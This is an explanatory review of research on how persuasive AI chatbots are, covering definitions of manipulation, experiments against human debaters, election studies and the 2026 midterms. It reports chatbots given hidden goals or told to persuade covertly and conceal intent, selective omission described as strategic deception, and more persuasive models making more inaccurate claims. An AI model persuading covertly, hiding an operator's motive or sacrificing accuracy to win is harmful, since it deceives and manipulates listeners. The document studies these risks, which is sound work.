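# Should the arguments of highly persuasive AI systems be checked by outsiders?

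## What would it mean to check an AI system's reasons?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and can write replies to messages. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People ask chatbots about medicines, savings, elections and family quarrels, and the chatbots usually give reasons for their answers. For example, a chatbot that recommends one savings account over another will mention the interest rate. Businesses, political campaigns and researchers also set up these systems to argue for a product, a candidate or a cause.

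The reader, the company that built the system, or somebody independent of both can test the reasons an AI system gives. Whether independent testing is a good idea is a question for AI governance, the field concerned with the rules and institutions around AI. Most of the field's vocabulary on this question comes from philosophy and psychology, where people still disagree about what several of the key words mean.

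### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether the methods are good or bad. Some philosophers reserve the word for appeals to reason, while others extend it to threats and force. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes both uses and adopts a definition between them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) gives a practical reason to use the broad sense, which is that a person or system instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix fair and unfair methods, so it helps to have one word for both.

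McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as a successful and intentional effort to influence someone. Whether a language model can persuade in this sense depends on whether software can have intentions, a question Jones and Bergen describe as unresolved. Defining persuasion by its effect avoids that question. If a resident changes her vote because of a chatbot's answer, the chatbot has persuaded her, whatever happened inside it.

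Rational persuasion works through reasons the listener can inspect and reject, while manipulation works by deceiving the listener or bypassing their judgment. Simon (2026) draws much the same contrast in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) adds the test that rational persuasion succeeds only when the evidence survives the listener's own scrutiny.

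Nobody has made the boundary of manipulation precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most attempts into accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery and as pressure, and each kind has difficult cases. A teenager who nags for a new phone tricks nobody, yet many people would call the nagging manipulative. A liar who misdirects someone may apply no pressure. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a survey of these theories, raises the suspicion that no definition will capture the idea. A chatbot could also nag or flatter, but the trickery account matters most to anyone who wants to check its reasons.

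A person can trick someone without saying anything false. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna is firmly pro-choice and knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would take as a reason to doubt her position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and she keeps the facts to herself. Everything she tells him is true, and her argument is coherent.

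Anna seems to have persuaded Bob rationally under a definition by the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, which McKenna discusses. It has four conditions: the speaker changes the listener's attitude, does so only by giving reasons, the listener changes because he recognises some of those reasons, and the speaker intends all of this. Anna meets all four. Breakey nonetheless calls what she does "rational manipulation", because she selects what Bob knows so that he will reach the view she wants. McKenna describes a similar case, in which a historian claims to set out the record plainly but picks only the facts that flatter a favourite figure. He allows that such a person may be persuading rationally and manipulating at the same time. Jones and Bergen use the selective choice of facts to illustrate why there may be no clear line between the two.

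By Breakey's definition, a one-sided case is manipulative only if the speaker wants to persuade, sincerely holds the thesis, knows of a true fact that the listener might count against it, and deliberately leaves that fact out. The listener must also have no compelling reason to expect the omission. This last condition excludes many cases, because people expect a salesperson or a politician to give one side, and jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them. So the same words can be fair advocacy to a listener who knows he is hearing an advocate and manipulation to one who thinks he is getting neutral advice. A transcript alone will therefore not always show whether manipulation took place, and whether such selection wrongs the listener is a separate question.

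### Five things to check in one message

Suppose a city is about to vote on its bus fares, and a resident asks a chatbot what to make of it. The reply, like the cities and the figures in it, is invented:

> Your city should stop charging bus fares. The city next to yours did so two years ago, and bus journeys there have risen by 30 per cent. Fares cover only a tenth of the cost of running your buses, so your city would lose little money. Free buses would mean fewer cars on your streets.

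A checker could ask whether a message's claims are true, whether its conclusion follows, what it leaves out, whether the stated reason is the system's actual reason, and how the message affects readers. A message can pass any one of these checks and fail the others.

The most familiar check is whether a claim is true. The reply contains three claims that someone could look up: the neighbouring city abolished fares two years ago, journeys rose by 30 per cent, and fares cover a tenth of costs. Researchers call the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation its claim density. The sentence about fewer cars is a prediction, so it can't be checked against a record.

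All three claims could be correct without the conclusion following from them. The extra bus journeys may come from people who used to walk or cycle, in which case the number of cars stays the same. The neighbouring city may have opened new routes in the same year. A tenth of the running costs may also be a large sum; if the buses cost 50 million a year to run, the city gives up 5 million. A checker can find these gaps by reading the argument carefully, without a database.

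Omissions are more troublesome. Suppose the neighbouring city cut evening services to make up for the lost fares, and its survey of new passengers found that most had previously walked. The message leaves out both facts, yet every line of it is still true. But every message leaves out nearly everything, so a checker needs some standard for which omissions count. Under Breakey's conditions, an omission counts if the speaker knows the fact and suspects the listener would treat it as important evidence for the other side. He accepts that speakers with little time may lead with their best points, but says this excuse becomes weaker in a long discussion. It would weaken quickly for a chatbot that can write several paragraphs in a second.

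"Knows" and "deliberately" are awkward words to apply to a language model. Jones and Bergen avoid a similar difficulty with deception by looking at behaviour. They call a system strategically deceptive if it can produce the true answer but selectively produces a misleading one when its instructions or rewards favour that. Omissions can be tested the same way, without deciding what the chatbot "knew". A checker can ask the same chatbot a neutral question about free buses. If the answer mentions the passenger survey, but the chatbot leaves the survey out when instructed to argue for free fares, the omission depends on the instructions.

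The stated reason may also have had little to do with why the chatbot recommended free fares. The offered reason, or justification, is what a system presents in support of a conclusion, while the operative reason is whatever produced the conclusion. Suppose a bus company runs the chatbot, the city pays the company per journey, and the company has told the chatbot to favour free fares. Traffic is then the offered reason and the instruction is the operative one. People often do this to each other, and some of the theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treat it as the defining feature of manipulation. On these theories, a manipulator misrepresents his intentions or presents a reason as good when he thinks it is bad.

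The explanation an AI system writes may not match the computation that led to its answer. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how closely the two match. Jones and Bergen list three possible sources of persuasive text: examples in the text the model learned from, rewards during later training, and instructions in the conversation. An investigator could read only the instructions directly.

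The operative reason matters because the resident can't verify everything about the buses. If she could, she would have little use for the company's motives, since a sound argument is sound whoever makes it. But she relies on the chatbot to choose which facts to mention, and the operative reason affects how far she can trust that choice. It also affects what the chatbot will tell the next resident, or what it will say next year when the evidence has changed.

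The remaining check is of the message's effect on people. A message might pass every other test and persuade nobody, or it might be badly argued and still shift thousands of votes. A checker can't determine this by reading the message and needs to run an experiment with people.

### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual design for measuring persuasion. Participants first rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned each of them either to a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them or, as a control, to a chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards they rated the policy again. The persuasive effect is the average shift in attitude, in points, compared with the control group.

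In the bus fare example, with invented numbers, average support is 45 in both groups before the conversations. Afterwards it is 57 among people who talked to the persuasive chatbot and 47 among people who chatted about something else. Support rose by 12 points in the first group and 2 in the second, so the effect is 10 points. People may answer differently simply because a researcher has asked them twice. Participants are assigned to groups at random because, if they chose their own conversation, those already warming to free buses might pick the chatbot that favours them, and their change in support would be wrongly attributed to the chatbot.

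Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. But the figure is an average, so everyone might have moved by 10 points, or one person in five by 50 and the rest not at all.

The measured effect of a persuasive chatbot depends on what the control group does. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the researchers had the control group read information cards that favoured one side. The difference between the groups therefore measures how much a conversation adds to slanted reading. A comparison with a chat about a neutral topic measures the whole effect of the argument, and the same chatbot would probably score higher. Effects measured in points are comparable only if the control groups did similar things.

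The size of an effect also does not show how the system produced it. A system could produce the same ten-point change with accurate evidence or with lies. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure how often a model uses manipulative cues, which they call propensity, separately from how much people's beliefs or behaviour change, which they call efficacy. They call this efficacy "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" because the change may come from either kind of influence.

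### Instructed, spontaneous and covert persuasion

Instructed persuasion is persuasion by a system whose operator has told it to argue for a position. The operator is whoever deploys the system and writes its instructions, like the bus company. Those instructions can prescribe the method or only the goal. Akbulut and colleagues tested both. In one condition they told the model to use particular manipulative cues, and in another they gave it a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

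Chatbots also use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) coined a term for this in the title of their paper, *Spontaneous Persuasion*. In their opening example, a depressed student asks for advice, and the chatbot mentions that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode and that demand for campus counselling has risen by 40 per cent. They class the first remark as social proof (other people are in the same position) and the second as persuasion by evidence. Their list of techniques also includes appeals to logic, so the presence of a listed technique is not evidence of manipulation. It also does not show that the reader's mind changed.

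Whether persuasion is covert depends on what the listener can find out. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) describes covert deployments as those in which a system interacts with people without reliable disclosure of automation or intent. An operator can reveal one and hide the other. Of the notices in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), one disclosed that participants were talking to an AI chatbot, and another disclosed that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) included a condition in which the models had instructions both to persuade and to conceal that they were doing so. The resident with the bus question is a milder case. She knows that she is talking to a machine but not that a bus company is behind it, so she has no reason to look for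 the other side of the argument.

### Who counts as external

Writers on auditing use "external" in nearly opposite ways. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defines an external auditor as an independent party hired by the organisation, and a third-party auditor as one the organisation does not hire, such as a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit group. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines external oversight as coming from parties with no direct employment or contractual ties to the organisation under examination, so a consultant paid by the organisation may not qualify.

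The stricter sense is better suited to checking arguments. External scrutiny means that a party independent of both the developer and the listener tests the reasons offered, or their effects. A developer's own safety team does not count, and neither does a resident who looks up the bus figures for herself. The bus company is neither developer nor listener, but it does not count either, because it is an operator with a stake in the answer. Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested a Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, so their work is internal, however careful. Hackenburg and colleagues, who work at universities and at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models from several companies and count as external.

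How much an outsider can check depends on what they can access. With only the message, they can check whether its reasons support its conclusion. Public records may settle the facts and reveal some of the omissions. Identifying the operative reason requires the operator's instructions and probably some access to the system, and measuring the message's effect requires willing participants. An outsider who is independent of the developer and the listener may still not be neutral about the subject. For example, a drivers' association that opposes free buses would have its own reasons to find fault with an argument for them.

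## How persuasive are AI systems, in experiments and in ordinary use?

Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from experiments that pay people to talk to a chatbot. In these experiments, AI systems now change more minds than champion debaters do. There is less evidence from ordinary use, and it mostly points to much smaller effects.

### Against champion debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues sought out people who could match an AI at persuasion. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three dealt with British policy proposals. A typical conversation took six turns and 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

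The least practised human persuaders were random workers on Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. To find gifted amateurs, the researchers also ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 Prolific workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They voted on which policies to argue for, had three weeks' notice, and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

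People in all these groups could earn money by being persuasive. The best tenth of the random workers received £10 each, and the top four persuaders in every other group won between £250 and £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which averaged about £8 and was larger the more persuasive they were relative to the AI.

The effects in this table are in points, measured against a neutral chat.

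| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Their effect | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random workers | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems' own effect was therefore about 13 or 14 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the lead, a range that allows for chance in who took part, runs from 3.1 to 6.1 points for the debaters and from 4.3 to 7.5 points for the canvassers.

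The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, since an average could hide a few very good ones. The best one scored 9.9 points, 4 below the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

Coaching did little to close the gap between the debaters and the AI. Forty-three debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by 1 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached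 debaters disappeared.

The AI's advantage therefore depends on how much information it can deliver, and on a medium faster than speech, since nobody can speak 300 words in a second. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that humans may do better in speech or in person. They also acknowledge that people may listen differently to someone they know, which these experiments did not test because all the persuaders were strangers to their audience.

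### Money, and the months afterwards

Hackenburg and colleagues' remaining experiment measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after the conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from Appco UK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves.

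The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, and donors gave larger amounts. Giving away part of a small windfall is easier than signing up for a monthly payment, but the experiment measured donations of real money rather than opinions reported on a scale.

The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, in a follow-up that they had not preregistered (publicly planned in advance). In the policy experiments, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants from the donation experiment received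 another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

The AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk by about six-sevenths, from 12.9 points to 1.9. That any effect remained so long after a quarter of an hour of typing is notable, and hard to explain as participants simply telling researchers what they wanted to hear. But 1.9 points is the better guide to what one conversation does to public opinion by the time of a distant election. It is an open question whether repeated conversations would have a cumulative effect or only produce the same temporary shift each time.

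### Voters in three elections

People may hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about policy proposals. *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), published in *Nature*, reports experiments on such views during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot promoting one side or the other, then measured changes in opinions and voting intentions.

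In the American experiment, participants explained their preferences in writing, then talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that had received their explanations. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over 2 points towards him. Talking to a chatbot that agreed with them strengthened participants' existing views.

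The effects were larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States, at up to 10 points among opposition supporters. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes David Rand, a senior author of the study, as saying that roughly one in ten respondents in those countries changed their voting intention, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. Rand added that changing an intention is not the same as changing a vote. About a third of the American effect remained a month later. Participants were persuaded even though they knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI.

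AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* says the American shift of 3.9 points was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, but this compares voters in different elections. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, directly compares chatbots with campaign videos on three political issues. Some participants talked to a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, others watched a video of 30 to 60 seconds, and a placebo group did neither. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the video.

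The two results are hard to reconcile fully because the topics, models and instructions all differed. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarises a pooled analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025. That analysis also found AI systems about as persuasive as humans on average, with wide differences between models, between topics, and between conversations and one-off messages. The claim that AI beats human experts therefore rests mainly on recent models holding long text conversations, and does not extend to every chatbot or every kind of message.

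### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to do something, such as vote, sign or give. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, involving 14,779 people, in which chatbots tried to persuade British adults to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. Participants who said they were willing to sign were counted only if they then went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

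Compared with a neutral chat, a persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in the other. In the experiment with the smaller effect, participants also gave the organisation about 8 pence more from a bonus payment. They did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money for it, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded a petition about child poverty.

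The versions of the chatbot that shifted opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The researchers compared the effect on support for the petition with the effect on signing for 15 combinations of model and conversation type in one experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the other. If opinion change were driving the signatures, the two effects should rise together. Their correlation was 0.05 across the combinations and 0.18 across the strategies, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that combined all the others raised it by 23.7 points.

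One explanation is that persuading people differs from mobilising those who already agree. Someone who has favoured nuclear disarmament for 20 years can sign a petition for it without changing her mind. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among people who had.

The missing correlation concerns differences between versions of the chatbot, so it doesn't show whether people who changed their minds were more likely to sign. Samples of fifteen and eight data points are also too small to rule out a moderate relationship, and all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation to predict. The result does undermine the common assumption that a chatbot that shifts attitudes more than another will also produce more signatures or donations. A small effect on attitudes doesn't guarantee a small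 effect on behaviour either.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues in passing

In all the experiments so far, the researchers picked the subject and the participants had agreed to talk. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment much closer to everyday use. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

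Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread around the average. If it were 25 points on a 0–100 scale, for example, the covert effect would be a little under 1 point and the open one 9 points. Kalla also expresses the effects as equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

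Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is strong evidence against one fear, that a company could turn its users against a policy by having its chatbot slip in arguments over a couple of months. The two groups were part of the same experiment, so differences between studies can't explain the gap between them.

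The size of the covert effect depends on how often the policy came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. A person who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets might never mention economic policy. The average of 0.034 could mean that the chatbot rarely argued for the policy, or that it argued often and convinced almost nobody. The two cases have different implications for people who talk politics with a chatbot every day. Timing may matter too. If the researchers measured attitudes soon after the open conversation, the effect had little time to fade, and Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up shows how much such effects can fade.

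Kalla's argument about force also applies less well to a resident who asks a chatbot whether her city should abolish bus fares. She raised the topic herself, and she may read the whole answer carefully because she wants one. The argument applies better to covert persuasion about a policy she never asked about. One experiment on one economic policy can't settle how much a slanted answer affects someone who asked for advice.

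### What the paid experiments add

The experiments that found large effects ensured that participants had the persuasive conversation, but outside experiments most people never start one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people's exposure to different content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, so reaching more people can matter more than having a better argument.

Experiments also secure attention that AI systems may not get in ordinary use. Participants paid about £12 an hour have a reason to spend a quarter of an hour reading 300-word replies, but someone who gets the same replies from a campaign can put the phone away. Simon considers persuasiveness "the 'easy' part" and getting someone's attention the hard one. The participants also volunteered, and people who would refuse such a conversation may respond differently.

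The choice of topic also matters. Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters choose the policies they expected to argue best, and the AI argued for the same ones. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, an experiment on disclosure, concentrated on issues that had produced relatively strong effects before, because it was meant to test whether a notice reduces persuasion where persuasion occurs. Both designs are sensible, but their results don't estimate the effect on political issues in general. In everyday use, the user picks the topic, and the system may have no side to argue.

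The available evidence does not support the idea that people respond better to an advocate who is open about trying to persuade them, which could have explained part of the difference in Kalla's experiment. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers had an AI argue against participants' conspiracy beliefs and told one group beforehand that it would try to persuade them. Belief still fell by 9.1 points in that group, with no detectable difference from the standard version. In the disclosure experiment, which had 1,500 British participants in July 2026, revealing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive. If openness doesn't help, the large effect of Kalla's open conversation more likely came from the conversation happening and staying on the subject.

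A chatbot's arguments cost almost nothing to produce, but campaigns still have to pay to reach people, which also limits how much AI can save them. Simon reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, with this expense included, AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Campaigns would certainly want that saving of about a quarter to a half.

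These limits apply less to the companies that run the big chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a developer does not have to pay for their attention. The covert effect in Kalla's experiment, the most relevant one here, was small. But a shift equivalent to 1 percentage point, if it held across 10 million users, would be 100,000 people. It is unknown whether it would hold for other policies and other users.

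### AI in the 2026 US midterms

The congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which American campaigns used AI tools on a large scale, and most of the money went on advertisements. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks election advertising, had found 220 political adverts made at least partly with AI, costing more than $137 million, compared with less than $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) reports these figures and the group's warning that they were almost certainly too low. Republicans and their allies accounted for 88 per cent of the spending. By the end of October the total had reached at least $187 million, according to Tadepalli.

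Much of AI's appeal to campaigns was its lower cost. One campaign ad maker put the cost of a scene at about $200,000 with AI and $2 million by conventional filming. Some adverts used AI to invent events. One appeared to depict Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". A video can't answer a viewer's objection, so its success or failure is weak evidence about the conversational skill that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. According to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026), the New York University Center for Technology Policy suggested that AI adverts were more likely to mobilise voters or raise money than to change anyone's choice of candidate.

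Text messages were a closer match, because several firms offered chatbots that exchange texts with voters on a campaign's behalf. A human usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Tom Carroll, whose company Convos sells such a service, said in July that it had reached about half of its target of more than 100 campaigns for the year. Campaigns typically load the chatbot with their own speeches, press releases and website, and Carroll told CBS News that his chatbot discusses only that material (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*).

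Some of these chatbots mainly record what voters care about, while others try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia who described himself as fairly opposed to AI, used one because he wanted voters to feel that somebody was listening. Katie Harbath, a political technology consultant, thought campaigns were still experimenting. Traditional texting companies doubted whether the method was ethical or useful.

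These conversations reach few people, according to the firms' own figures. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a Democratic firm, told CBS News that the firm had sent over 3 million texts and had more than 35,000 conversations, or a little over one per 100 texts. He had earlier told KERA News that 5 to 10 per cent of people respond and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. These figures may be compatible if the firm texts each person several times, but they come from someone selling the product. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, gives a much lower response rate for one campaign, 1.7 per cent of targeted voters.

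A campaign that contacted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies at the lower response rate. If Santalucia's share holds, 170 to 340 of those voters would have a long exchange. At his higher rates, 500 to 2,000 would. If one in 25 of those who had a long exchange switched sides, as in the American election experiment, the campaign would win over about 7 to 80 voters.

Even that may be too many, since people who answer a campaign's texts may already support it. But the petition experiments suggest that chatbots are best at getting existing supporters to act. Those conversations might therefore do more to raise turnout and donations than to change minds, and neither the vendors' reply rates nor polls on candidate preference would measure that effect.

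Phone calls had gone worse in 2024, when Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Ohio, used an AI system to make almost 1,000 calls to voters in five minutes. According to his account in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't*, nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice introduce itself as an AI volunteer.

### Where are the large effects?

Tadepalli, writing two weeks after the midterms, argues that if AI persuasion were as powerful in ordinary use as it is in experiments, someone should have noticed by now, since campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to it. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of spending on AI adverts but lost badly, and the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He reasons that if AI messages had produced a late swing, it should have favoured Republicans.

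He also cites covert influence operations run out of Russia, China and Iran. OpenAI's first report on such operations described five that had used its models. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, and some resorted to using ChatGPT to reply to their own posts. He sees many automated accounts on social media but no sign that they convince anyone. He thinks AI is more persuasive in experiments because they are "easy-mode persuasion", with a willing audience that trusts the AI by default.

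The argument is strong against the most dramatic predictions. If a campaign could cheaply move the average voter by 10 points, American politics in 2026 would probably have looked different, and vendors would be advertising stronger results than reply rates.

The election is much weaker evidence against effects of a point or two. An election result has many causes, and nobody observed the same election without AI. The Republicans might have lost by more without their adverts, or the adverts might have made no difference or backfired. The polling error is consistent with all three. A four-point error is also large enough to hide a one-point effect, and the polls would already have counted any voter who changed sides before a pollster called them. These adverts were also not conversations, which further limits the evidence.

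The influence operations are also an imperfect test, because OpenAI could describe only the ones it had caught, and people running a successful operation have good reason to avoid attention. The earliest cases also predate the models that beat the debaters. The accounts that convince nobody may be unrepresentative, since a reader can recognise a clumsy bot but may never learn that a more careful one changed her mind.

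Kalla's experiment is better evidence than Tadepalli's essay for much the same conclusion, because random assignment provides the comparison that an election lacks. A campaign could run a similar test by having its chatbot text a random half of its list and then comparing the two halves' turnout in public voting records. Those records show whether each person voted but not for whom, so measuring changed minds would still require a survey.

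## Can listeners judge an AI system's arguments for themselves?

In experiments, listeners are bad at accepting a persuasive AI's true claims while rejecting its false ones, partly because the AI makes so many claims and partly because listeners rarely find out which ones were wrong. Short warnings make people harder to persuade, but the experiments so far don't show that warnings help them pick out the bad arguments.

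### What makes an AI persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers extracted 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and checked them, mostly with another AI model.

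The researchers compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. A model trained with ten times as much computing power shifted opinions by about 1.6 points more. Giving the model information about the listener, such as age, party and existing opinions, added less than half a point. Post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from its main body of text, raised persuasion by as much as 51 per cent. Prompting, or changing the model's written instructions, raised it by up to 27 per cent.

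The most successful form of post-training used a second model as a judge. The researchers trained the judge on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive each reply would be. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the listener saw only the one the judge scored highest. Among models that anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

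The researchers prompted the models with one of eight strategies, which included telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, and simply being as persuasive as possible. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction to be persuasive. Appealing to moral values did worse than the simple instruction.

Strategies that produced more fact-checkable claims also tended to persuade more. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between claim density and persuasion was 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. With so few strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect. Across all conditions in the three experiments, claim density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

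The AI that beat the champion debaters also relied on making many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 fact-checkable claims in its average conversation, compared with about 12 for the version held to human speed and message length, which only tied with the coached debaters. Participants also rated the slower version about 12 points lower out of 100 on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell about half as much.

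The link between claim count and persuasion is partly correlational, because the researchers randomly assigned the limits on speed and length but not the number of claims. Those limits did cause the drop in persuasion, but a short, slow message also has less room for explanation and leaves the listener waiting for a minute and a half, so having fewer claims may not be the only reason for the drop. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in average effect, but group averages usually correlate much more strongly than individual results do. Claims predicted persuasion better than words did, which is some evidence that content matters as well as length.

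The debaters' results suggest that the number of claims isn't the whole explanation. After coaching, they made 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. Their persuasiveness barely changed. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as the debaters and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or done something else well that a count of claims doesn't measure.

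Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade more people. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about, or the number of claims might make the case look strong. Their data can't separate these explanations. A listener who is impressed by the length of the list may not be judging the argument at all, unlike one who is adding up the evidence.

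### More persuasive models were less accurate

Most of the models' claims in the *Science* study were accurate. The fact-checking model scored each claim from 0 to 100, and 81 per cent scored above 50. But the changes that made models more persuasive, including the instruction to use facts and evidence, also tended to make them less accurate. With that instruction, 62 per cent of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the share of accurate claims fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

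Similarly, post-training that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Choosing the reply predicted to be most persuasive lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. However, training models to imitate successful persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points and had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness.

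The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent for the average system in the study. A listener would therefore hear about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

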